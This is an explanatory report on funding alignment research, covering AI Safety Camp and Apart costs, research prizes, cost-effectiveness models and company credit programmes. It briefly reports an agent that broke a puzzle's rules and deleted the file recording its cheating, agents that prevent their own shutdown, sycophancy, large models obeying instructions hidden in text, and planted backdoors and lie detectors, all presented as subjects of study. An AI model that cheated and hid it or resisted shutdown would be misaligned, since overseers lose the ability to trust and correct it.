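Apart estimated in November 2025 that it cost about $1,000 to support someone through the Studio and $5,000 through the Fellowship. A hackathon cost $12,500 and could take more than 300 people, or about $42 each. These costs look low. An earlier claim, that $100,000 pays for four peer-reviewed papers, is hard to reconcile with Apart's own budget. At that rate, the $954,800 it wanted for the following year would have produced 38 papers, but it planned 10 to 15. Dividing the whole budget by that target gives $64,000 to $95,000 per paper, which overstates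 the cost per paper because the budget also covered the hackathons.

### Arb's estimate of what the camp achieves

In 2024 the camp paid Arb Research, a small consultancy, to assess its results. Sam Holton, who led the work, began with a simple model from the economics of growth:

Output of a field = number of researchers × effort × productivity × how well they are matched to projects

The last three have limits, since people can only work so many hours and the matching can't be better than perfect, but the number of researchers can keep growing. A short part-time camp is also unlikely to make anyone permanently more productive, so Holton focused on how many people it had brought into the field.

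The model is reasonable over decades, but it does not show what the field lacks now. If the main shortage is of supervisors, as Żurek suggests, adding beginners won't help much until some of them can supervise.

Holton examined the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Excluding the camp project and any follow-up to it, 21 of them (21%) had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. Thirteen of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. The other eight (7.9% of the 101) had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

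Arb also surveyed 249 participants from across all the camps, and 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. The four make up 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of everyone surveyed if the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply.

Holton estimated a conversion rate of 5–10%, and was 70% confident that the true rate lay in that range. The publication search deserves more weight than the survey because it didn't depend on who chose to reply. But it rests on a count of only eight people out of 101, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

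The cost per new researcher is the cost of running the camp for 100 people, divided by the number of them it converts.

| Cost per 100 participants | 5 converted | 10 converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The cheapest outcome costs a tenth as much as the most expensive because the budget varies by a factor of five and the conversion rate by a factor of two. Stipends probably account for most of the difference in budget. The camp's bare-bones budget was $58,000, almost all for organisers' salaries, with nothing for participants. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to run 40 with them.

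Arb's summary and the camp's later fundraising used the two middle figures, $12,000 to $30,000. The lower figure combines the unpaid camp's cost with the low conversion rate, and the higher figure combines the paid camp's cost with the high rate. This would make sense if paying participants doubled the conversion rate, but the assessment doesn't show that it does. If stipends make no difference to the rate, an unpaid camp produces a new researcher for $6,000 to $12,000 and a paid camp for $30,000 to $60,000. The unpaid camp's figure leaves out participants' time, which at $20 an hour would add $26,000 to $52,000 per new researcher.

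### How far to trust the estimate

The camp paid Arb for the assessment, and both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had been participants in the camp. Arb disclosed this and said that Holton, who had no connection with the camp, had investigated independently, although the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had no plans to hire Arb again. A critic replied that people hesitate to upset whoever is paying them even when they expect no further work.

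The survey has a more specific problem. Arb names its own co-founder, Leech, as a typical example of the people who called the camp pivotal. One of the four answers in the survey's most important result therefore seems to have come from a director of the company conducting it. (In one place, the assessment says there were five such answers.) Leech may be quite right about what the camp did for him, but Arb should have left him out of the count. The publication search doesn't have this weakness, at least if he wasn't among the eight.

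Another reader objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Holton agreed, and said this was why the main estimate used only the fourth to sixth camps, which were all online and more alike. That is a good answer for those three camps, but the programme has since grown and now relies on leads from an open call, so a 7.9% conversion rate from the older format may not apply to the current one.

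The most serious objection is that Arb counted people, when a few of them probably produce most of the valuable research. Arb avoided judging quality because it is difficult, and gave examples instead. It considered Fabien Roger of Redwood Research typical of the eight who changed career, and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI the most impactful. It also singled out Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research among those who called the camp pivotal in the survey. Linsefors accepted that a few outstanding alumni matter a great deal, and said she had asked Arb to interview the most successful ones for a second report.

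Those names count in the camp's favour. If the camp was decisive in bringing even one researcher of that standard into the field, it has probably repaid the cost of a whole edition. But nobody compared participants with similar people who hadn't attended, and anyone who signs up is presumably already on the way into the field.

Several programmes can also count the same person as a researcher they produced. One reader of the assessment left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, attended two rounds of MATS and then received more than a year of funding for independent research.

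Holton compared the camp with other ways of spending the money. From the Long-Term Future Fund's records, Arb estimated that a year of grant-funded training cost $53,000 and a year of supporting a researcher $80,000. Holton guessed that creating researchers was slightly more valuable than giving more money to established ones, partly because governments or companies might pay the newcomers' later salaries. If they don't, the initial cost hardly matters. Creating a researcher for $30,000 and supporting them for five years would cost the same donors $430,000. (Readers also tried converting Arb's result into quality-adjusted research years, a unit for comparing programmes.)

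### How both organisations nearly ran out of money

AI Safety Camp almost closed for lack of funding, even though it produces researchers cheaply. It ran its ninth edition in early 2024 without funds, and confirmed that the organisers had received no income for it. They said there would be no tenth edition unless they could raise at least $28,000. A former participant who was then working at Apollo gave €5,000, saying that it seemed "insane" for the camp to go unfunded.

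Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said he had recommended against a grant because he was excited about only a few of the research leads for the 2023 camp. He thought they were markedly worse than in earlier years, so the camp's past results didn't reassure him. This was a fair way to judge a programme that depends on its leads. Linsefors answered that nobody may yet have thought of the solution to alignment, so it is better to let people pursue their own ideas than to have experts pick the topics.

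The tenth edition went ahead in 2025, with stipends only for people in low-income countries (AI Safety Camp), and the eleventh followed in 2026. The organisers had asked for $40,000 to run the eleventh edition with 25 projects. For the twelfth, they were asking for $126,000 to cover basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March 2026 and had up to $90,000 still available. The camp looks more secure than in 2024, but still has to raise money for one edition at a time.

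Apart had its own crisis in 2025, when it announced that its money would run out in June and asked for $954,800. Nearly three quarters of that was to pay eight staff for a year. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a small donor who had attended a hackathon asked why an organisation with eight employees had no reserves, and whether it had grown too fast.

Apart replied that it had been confident of getting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and had not realised how short of money the fund was. The application was the second-highest rated of those its grant investigator handled, but it asked for too much money. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and only two or three funders pay for the general costs of such organisations. Apart also admitted that it had planned its growth assuming donations would keep rising as they had from 2022 to 2024. So the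 donor was largely right about the hiring, but Apart could hardly have saved money from grants that barely covered a year's work.

Apart survived at a smaller size. Esben Kran, its co-founder and chief executive, became chairman while building a for-profit company, and stayed on as interim chief executive until the board found a replacement (Apart Research). By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for. It still ran five hackathons in the months after the appeal, one with more than 1,000 participants.

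Apart also runs fellowships with partner organisations, in which outside experts set the projects. One fellowship, organised with Atlas Computing, opened in 2026 and focused on proving that software does what its designers intended. It required at least eight hours a week and was unpaid by default (Apart Research). Partners bring expertise and sometimes money, but newcomers have less chance to pursue their own ideas.

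### Who takes part outside the usual cities

An online programme should be able to reach people who will not move to Berkeley. The Alignment Project had applicants from 42 countries but made grants in only eight. Apart says its events have reached more than 200 locations (Apart Research), but a location can have only a handful of participants.

Better figures exist for the Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026, which Apart ran with support from Schmidt Sciences. It had 17 hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and teams submitted 216 reports. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) gives the results by city, which add up to these country totals.

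| Country (number of hubs) | Reports | Reports in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| India (2) | 35 | 4 |
| South Africa (2) | 23 | 5 |
| Vietnam (3) | 17 | 6 |
| Mexico (2) | 14 | 1 |
| Colombia (1) | 11 | 6 |
| Brazil (2) | 8 | 4 |
| Argentina (1) | 7 | 3 |
| Bolivia (1) | 5 | 0 |
| Zambia (1) | 4 | 0 |
| Zimbabwe (1) | 4 | 1 |
| Tanzania (1) | 1 | 0 |

Of the 129 reports from the hubs, 23% reached the top fifth, compared with about 15% of the 87 from elsewhere. That suggests working in the same room helps, or that keener teams go to hubs. However, four of the six winning teams apparently worked outside the hub cities, including one that took part remotely from Cali, Colombia.

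Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, organised the Bogotá hub in six weeks. For about 40 places, 179 people applied. Gelves accepted around 60, of whom 33 turned up and 25 submitted a report. The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes and judging, which Apart covered. One winning team compiled data on drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia, which may be valuable but isn't alignment research. A team with an honourable mention did work closer to alignment, studying why models become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they act as agents.

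The two Mexican hubs, in Mérida and Guadalajara, were cheaper still. AI Safety México spent about $35 per person on 65 people because universities and local government provided free venues. None of the participants had published on AI safety, and many arrived expecting to build a product rather than do research. They submitted 19 reports, including those from remote teams. Four ranked in the top half of all submissions, compared with the nine or ten expected from an average group. The organisers considered this notable for beginners, though most of the other entrants were probably beginners too. In Vietnam, 16 people attended the hub in Da Nang (*Global South AI Safety Hackathon*). It produced one report, which ranked in the top 5%.

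In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey after the event said they were trying to move into AI safety. Nine were continuing their project or starting related work, and another five planned to when they had the resources. About half of those who attended didn't answer, and enthusiasm just after a successful weekend poorly predicts what people will be doing a year later. Gelves also advised treating the figure about career plans with caution. By July, the group had held a reunion and one-to-one meetings and was discussing a research group on AI control. One Mexican project, on how a medium-sized country might regulate AI to protect its sovereignty, won a place in Apart's Fellowship.

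Several practical problems make it hard to continue. The internet at the Bogotá venue was so unreliable that participants used their own mobile data, and they paid for their own computing because the hub had no credits. Apart had told donors the previous November that each hackathon team received $400 of free compute, so either the offer didn't cover this event or the credits never reached Bogotá. The strongest technical mentors were available only online, because most of Colombia's technical AI safety experts live abroad.

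Gelves thinks the organiser's time was the tightest limit, rather than talent or money. All the outreach and follow-up had to fit around a full-time job, and people who wanted to keep working had nobody to organise the next step. But this is also a shortage of money, since Gelves asks for a salary to organise full-time. The average funding for a Manifund project would pay for seven weekends like the one in Bogotá, or for someone to work between weekends for part of a year, but a regrantor would need to have heard of the organiser.

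## Prizes and contests for alignment research

Prize organisers, like Apart with its weekend projects, judge work without considering who did it, but they award cash to the best entries. The organiser publishes a question, anyone may answer it, and judges or a computer program pick the winners. Unlike a grant, a prize pays only after the results are in. Entrants therefore need no degree, employer or reference, but they bear the cost if their work is unsuccessful.

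A $40,000 grant covers several months of a researcher's rent whatever the experiment finds. A $40,000 prize with a one-in-ten chance of winning is worth $4,000 on average, and any money arrives after the rent is due. Contests therefore suit people with a salary or savings, and questions someone can make progress on in a few evenings. Sponsors like contests because they can keep the money if no entry is good enough.

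### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of alignment, ran a contest in early 2022 on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, though the system may have information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to reveal such information. But a reporter can do just as well in training by giving whatever answer a person watching the footage would believe.

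In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any training method that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, and $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that was new to ARC. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

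Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up the fake picture a little faster each time, an honest reporter gives the same answer throughout. A dishonest one reports a theft until the switch is too quick for the camera, then says the diamond is safe. ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

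ARC found a counterexample to every main family of proposals and had already considered most of the approaches itself. According to ARC's notices, its later work on ELK centred on the separate open problem of when quantities can be presumed independent. The winning ideas therefore don't seem to have shaped what ARC did next.

But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and $1,400 per proposal may have been cheap for that. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and came away understanding the problem, though without a solution worth getting excited about. If 25 hours was typical, the 141 proposals that won nothing took about 3,500 hours, nearly two years of full-time work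 for one person.

Prize organisers also have to decide who gets credit for an idea, and few winners are likely to share it as carefully as David Dalrymple, who received $5,000 for an earlier proposal. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he said the idea would have been about half as likely without a comment by Scott Viteri. He split the credit for that half equally between them and suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

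### The Inverse Scaling Prize

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Such tasks might reveal undesirable behaviours that training reinforces more in larger models.

In one winning entry, Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu asked models for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder", as in the proverb. Another team told models to capitalise some sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Small models did this, but large ones tended to obey the instructions in the sentences. This weakness is now a security concern when AI agents read email.

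The organisers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), reports 99 submissions over two rounds and 11 prizes, all third prizes. The organisers wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had found no robust, major long-term problem to justify the grand prize. Five second prizes and ten third prizes were to share the $150,000, so presumably a third prize was worth less than $10,000 and the organisers paid out less than half of what they had offered. If they had instead given a grant for each of the 99 submissions, they could not have recovered the money spent on work that fell short.

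Other researchers used the winning tasks, partly to show that the trends don't last. Google researchers found that a larger model's performance recovered on some of them. One organiser objected that they had made some tasks easier, for instance by including a worked example, and the researchers revised their paper. OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on another winning task. The contest produced useful tests, but they were a poor guide to how later models would behave.

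### The AI Alignment Awards

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes a contest that offered up to $100,000 for progress on two questions. The first was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was how to design a capable system that lets people switch it off.

According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*, seven of the 118 submissions won between $5,000 and $16,000 each, for a total of $61,000. The top prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later, so that they have no reason to interfere. Thornley and colleagues have since trained simple agents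 along these lines in small simulated worlds.

Judges sometimes rewarded understanding rather than a usable result. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on how systems learn the wrong goals, although the judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising". Rewarding understanding is reasonable, but it makes the prize more like a grant to a promising person.

Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen won $6,000 for using language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Perez advised the contest and took no share. They found, among other things, that larger models are more prone to sycophancy. Other researchers have since used the questions widely. This is probably the most influential of the winning entries, and also the one that the prize did least to bring about, since a chance at $6,000 is little incentive to build 154 datasets.

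The AI Alignment Prize, an older contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, had the same difficulty. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. One reader complained that the contest no longer seemed worth entering because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway.

Funders who offer prizes still have to pay for expert judgement. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest, whose main prizes totalled $39,000. Some of the rest presumably paid for judging and publicity.

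### Contests in 2025 and 2026

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | 56 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | Under $110,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 12 | $66,000 |
| SafeBench, 2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | 295 | 9 | $3,750 |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced the results of SafeBench, a contest for new tests of AI safety. The $50,000 first prize went to AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents do their work while under attack. AgentDojo's developers had released it the year before (Invariant Labs, *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition*, 2025), so the prize money can't have paid for the work, though the hope of winning might have encouraged it.

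The Misalignment Bounty attracted the most entries for the least money. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) describe collecting examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals and paying $250 to $1,000 for the best nine. In the top entry, an agent broke a puzzle's rules and then deleted the file recording that it had cheated. Entrants could adjust a scenario until the agent misbehaved, so the collection shows how agents can misbehave but not how often they do. The judging criteria included "viral potential", which suits an awareness campaign better than a research programme.

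In July 2026, 19 teams competed for a $50,000 pool in Aletheia's Quest by building detectors of AI lies. The research group EleutherAI (2026) led for most of the month, but a team called SAIN Groningen overtook it on the last day. The organisers had yet to decide the final placings using unseen data. EleutherAI complained that one of the two practice datasets was almost trivial, because a detector supplied by the organisers scored 0.96 on it, where 1 is perfect. It also tested five simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that each tended to mistake lies for honest statements and honest statements for lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. EleutherAI released its methods and test data, which may prove more useful than the ranking.

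The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has returned to prizes with a question much closer to its main research. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for programs that estimate a small random neural network's average output, ideally by analysing its parameters instead of running it on many inputs. A computer scores the entries, which avoids much of the judging that ELK required. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC also set aside $30,000 for ideas that improve its understanding, because a high score might come from opaque code that nobody can learn from.

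ARC encourages entrants to use AI, and AI may soon dominate contests of this kind. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had devised better fixes for well-defined alignment failures than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Ranked prizes become easy to exploit if anyone can enter many agents under several names. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) points out that an entrant with two improvements can submit them under two identities and collect two prizes. If entries are public, someone else can copy the leading entry, improve it slightly and win. Prizes have been open to unknown people because nobody checks who they are, but organisers may have to start checking.

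### How the Center for AI Safety compares programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs both research and contests, tried to compare prizes with other programmes on a single scale in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), defined as 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs meant to fool them.

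Other work counts for more or less. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of a scientist's, while an engineer's or PhD student's is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model adds up the following over a career of up to 60 years:

QARYs = role × ability × sum over years of (time on research × topic relevance × productivity × chance of still working in AI × 0.8^years from now)

A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with it minus the number without it. Suppose a programme spends $100,000 to reach 100 scientists and gives each a 1% chance of spending 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

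The 0.8 discounts future research by 20% a year. Research ten years from now counts for about 11% as much as research today, and even an endless career would be worth only five years of research at today's value. The Center for AI Safety argues that young fields often grow exponentially, so an early researcher influences many later ones, and it also considers a 30% discount plausible. Someone who thinks the most useful work must wait for more advanced models would want a much lower discount, or none.

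The Center for AI Safety applied the model to three of its own programmes. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a $65,000 contest to find hidden behaviours planted in AI models. The other two were a $110,000 workshop and a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows QARYs per $1 million as each set of assumptions is added to the model.

| Assumptions included | Trojan contest | Workshop | Social |
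|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of people | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Plus their roles | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| Plus relevance of their topics | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and the discount | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

The social comes out about 74 times better than the contest. Most of the gap comes from cost, which is about $15 a person for the social and $300 for the contest. Participants' roles widen the gap another sixfold, because many professors came to the social and many engineers entered the contest. Assumptions about topics then narrow it by about a third. The final discount hardly affects the ranking, because it cuts all three figures by a factor of about 14.

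The social cost $15 a head and had roughly 350 guests, with the Center for AI Safety counting more or less anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. It would have to produce 150 QARYs, or about five months of a scientist's work per guest. The estimate depends on guests shifting their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, which might be true of a few professors, but nobody measured it. The Center for AI Safety says that most of its assumptions came from "a short moment of thought", and that plausible views about which topics matter could change the result more than a thousandfold.

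### The AI Safety Camp in QARYs

Sam Holton tried the same unit on AI Safety Camp while discussing Arb's assessment with readers. Holton took $30,000 per new researcher, one of Arb's two middle estimates, and assumed that each would do ten years of research:

10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

A reader objected that ten years of work can't be worth ten QARYs at a 20% discount, and that engineers count for only a tenth as much as scientists. Holton revised the ten years to about 4.5, assumed that half the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the engineers:

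333 × 0.45 × 0.5 = about 75 QARYs per $1 million

If the newcomers waited three years before starting work, this figure would halve again. Using Arb's full range of $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, the 75 could be as high as 375 or as low as 38. The calculation also assumes that the newcomers' research is as relevant as work on adversarial robustness. If it were instead given the weight of 10 that the Center for AI Safety gives to research on hidden behaviours, the 75 would become 750, and the camp would come out ahead of the Trojan Detection Challenge. A donor therefore can't use these figures to choose between the camp and the challenge.

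The figure of 29,000 per $1 million also doesn't justify spending $1 million on parties, because that would pay for 192 of them and the same professors would keep attending. The Center for AI Safety makes a similar point, but doesn't conclude that prizes or workshops are a waste of money.

The model is more useful for comparing two versions of one programme, since many doubtful assumptions apply equally to both. The Center for AI Safety estimates that cutting the workshop's prize money by $75,000 would reduce its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The last $75,000 therefore achieved less than half as much per dollar as the workshop as a whole, which is a good reason to try smaller prizes.

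According to the model, the outcome most worth measuring is whether people change topic after taking part. The Center for AI Safety suggests comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. If a contest has a list of entrants, a publication search like Arb's would be a start.

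## Free model access and credits from AI companies

Outside researchers who study a commercial model normally pay its maker for every reply. Some AI companies cover part of this cost with credits, a prepaid allowance for using their models or computers. Credits don't include a salary or a mentor, so they mainly help people who already have both or can manage without them.

### What the companies offer

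OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and can take another four weeks to add the credits, which expire after a year. The programme covers research on alignment, as well as fairness, misuse and AI's effects on society. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support. However, its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes eligible applicants as nonprofits and people affiliated with a university or other research organisation, which may exclude independent researchers.

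Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program pays only for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants get $1,000, or more in rare cases, and staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. The program sometimes receives thousands of applications in a single week. Anthropic doesn't notify rejected applicants.

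Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers credits for safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invited proposals in August for up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models (training an existing model further on new examples). The company had just released two open-weight models of its own, and it would benefit directly from research on the first topic it listed, how to make such models safer to release.

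A $1,000 credit is ample for some experiments and far too small for others. The sycophancy experiment needs 2,000 replies. At two cents each, they would cost $40, so the credit would cover 25 variations of the test. If the experiment instead tested an AI agent on a long task at $5 a run, the credit would cover only 200 runs. If those runs were split evenly between two versions of the task, the difference between them would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Anthropic gives its own fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, a rate at which $1,000 would last about two days.

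Companies are much more generous to science in general than to alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each academic chosen would have access to OpenAI's most advanced models through 2027 and could invite four collaborators. Alignment researchers at universities could use these accounts to write code or check a proof, but chat accounts are poorly suited to sending thousands of test questions.

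### Querying, fine-tuning and inspecting

What a researcher can find out depends on how deep the access goes.

| Depth of access | A question it allows | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | How often does it abandon a right answer when the user disagrees? | Does it still represent the right answer internally when it gives the wrong one? |
| Fine-tuning it through a company's service | Does training it to write insecure code make it misbehave in unrelated conversations? | Which changes inside the model cause the wider misbehaviour? |
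| Inspecting its internals | Can the right answer be recovered from its internal activity? | Which of its training examples made it sycophantic? |

Anthropic's credits pay only for querying Claude. The company was offering fine-tuning of Claude as a preview through Amazon's cloud service, but the programme doesn't cover it. OpenAI's terms don't specify whether its credits can pay for fine-tuning. OpenAI's list of suggested topics includes how models work "mechanistically", although nobody can establish this about a closed model only by sending it text. A recipient could, however, develop a theory on an open-weight model and use the credits to check whether its predictions hold for OpenAI's models.

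Tinker credits pay for training open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab suggests, for example, training a model in defensive cybersecurity and measuring how much its attack skills also improve. Because the models are open-weight, a grantee with access to other computers could also inspect their internals, but not those of Claude or GPT, whose behaviour affects far more people.

Specialists disagree on how to classify fine-tuning access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access to a model's outputs from grey-box and white-box access, which expose progressively more of its internals, and groups fine-tuning separately with training data, source code and usage logs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning as part of white-box access when researchers can choose the loss function, the formula that scores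 the model's errors during training. For example, a researcher training a model to disagree politely can only give it examples through an ordinary fine-tuning service, but with a custom loss function could also penalise particular patterns in its internal activity.

Companies have good reason to keep their weights secret, since a stolen copy could be used without any safeguards. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that outsiders can study a model's internals through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or by working on the company's premises. A company would have to build and staff either arrangement, and neither credit programme includes such access.

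### The authorization gap

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines the authorization gap between receiving an AI tool and having permission to use it for the intended research. Lavinda, a chemist, had expected the terms of access programmes to contain many hidden institutional requirements.

Lavinda considered 15 routes by which academics could obtain AI models or compute, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Three had closed to applicants, and two others offered general cloud credits under published terms that did not mention AI. Of the remaining ten, OpenAI and Anthropic ran six, universities or consortia ran three, and the last was the NAIRR Pilot, a US government scheme for sharing computing resources. The public terms of all ten were then coded in two AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers.

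The original hypothesis failed because the two passes together found only three hidden requirements. The terms were usually clear about who could apply but often vague about what came next.

| Finding | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| States who may apply | 9 |
| Gives no duration for the access | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or outcome | 7 |
| Does not say who is liable for how the access is used | 5 or 7 |
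| Does not establish a clear path from award to intended use | 8 or 9 |

The last row combines confirmed problems with possible and unclear ones, and nearly all of them were possible or unclear. One pass confirmed a problem in just one programme, Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and the other confirmed none. The two passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes, and about three matches would be expected by chance. (The study's agreement score for this item is 0.275, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The figure shows that the terms often don't settle whether there is a problem, and it is weak evidence of how many researchers get stuck.

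Lavinda's evidence that researchers get stuck comes from one case, the author's own, involving a 25-seat workspace under a plan for scientific teams. The university required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted information, and what approval that would take. The system issued a ticket, but Lavinda had received no substantive answer eighteen days later or by the time the paper came out.

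One unanswered request can't show how common the problem is, as Lavinda acknowledges, and 18 days is not especially long for a university. Adding students to a shared workspace also raises more issues than one researcher sending invented questions to a model. Most of the ten programmes serve science in general. Only OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program are designed for safety research, and one of the two passes found no gap for OpenAI's.

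When credits expire, delays in approval leave researchers less time to use them. If a university takes three months to approve the use of OpenAI's credits, the researcher loses a quarter of the year. A university could prevent much of this delay by publishing who makes the decision, what documents they need and how long they normally take.

### When a model changes or disappears

Researchers also depend on the company to keep a model available and unchanged. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 learned within four days of its release that they could not rely on the model to stay available or unchanged.

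Fable 5 came out on 9 June with the hidden limits that Konwinski described. They affected requests for help with building frontier models. Anthropic's methods included rewriting the prompt and altering the model's internal activity, according to safety documentation quoted in Ready's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). After many researchers protested, including some who usually side with Anthropic, it apologised and made the limits visible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that they still apply, and would have preferred Anthropic to drop them altogether.

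The interference targeted one kind of request. If it had been spread evenly, it would have affected fewer than one of the 2,000 replies in the sycophancy experiment, but a study of whether Claude secretly sabotages AI research would ask for the kind of help it targeted. The researcher could then have mistaken Anthropic's safeguard for dishonesty that the model had learned in training. Visible limits avoid this mistake, though they may still make the study impossible.

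On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals, even those working for Anthropic in the United States, and that the company blocked everyone to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anyone halfway through an experiment with these models had to wait almost three weeks or start again on another model. Anthropic could not have prevented this by promising access, but researchers who had downloaded an open-weight model could have carried on.

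### Tests that the terms forbid

Some safety experiments require prompts that companies prohibit. For example, to test whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in conversation also refuses when acting as an agent, a researcher has to ask for that help hundreds of times. Neither company's credits come with an exemption from its usage policy.

Anthropic takes action when an organisation's rate of violations reaches a threshold. A study made up entirely of forbidden requests will reach that threshold sooner than a criminal who hides a few among ordinary ones. Anthropic also advises research groups to share a single account. If it suspended that account because one member tried to get past the safeguards, the whole group would lose access.

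Anthropic offers two ways around the rule. Researchers who specialise in defeating safeguards can apply to a programme that pays them for the flaws they find. People already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. The second option makes sense for the company because a colleague can vouch for the researcher, but it gives the most freedom to people Anthropic already knows and trusts.

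In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) complained of favouritism in OpenAI's access programmes, reporting a strong impression that knowing employees helped people get in. They also knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. The one case they named was that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without refunds, which quickly cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

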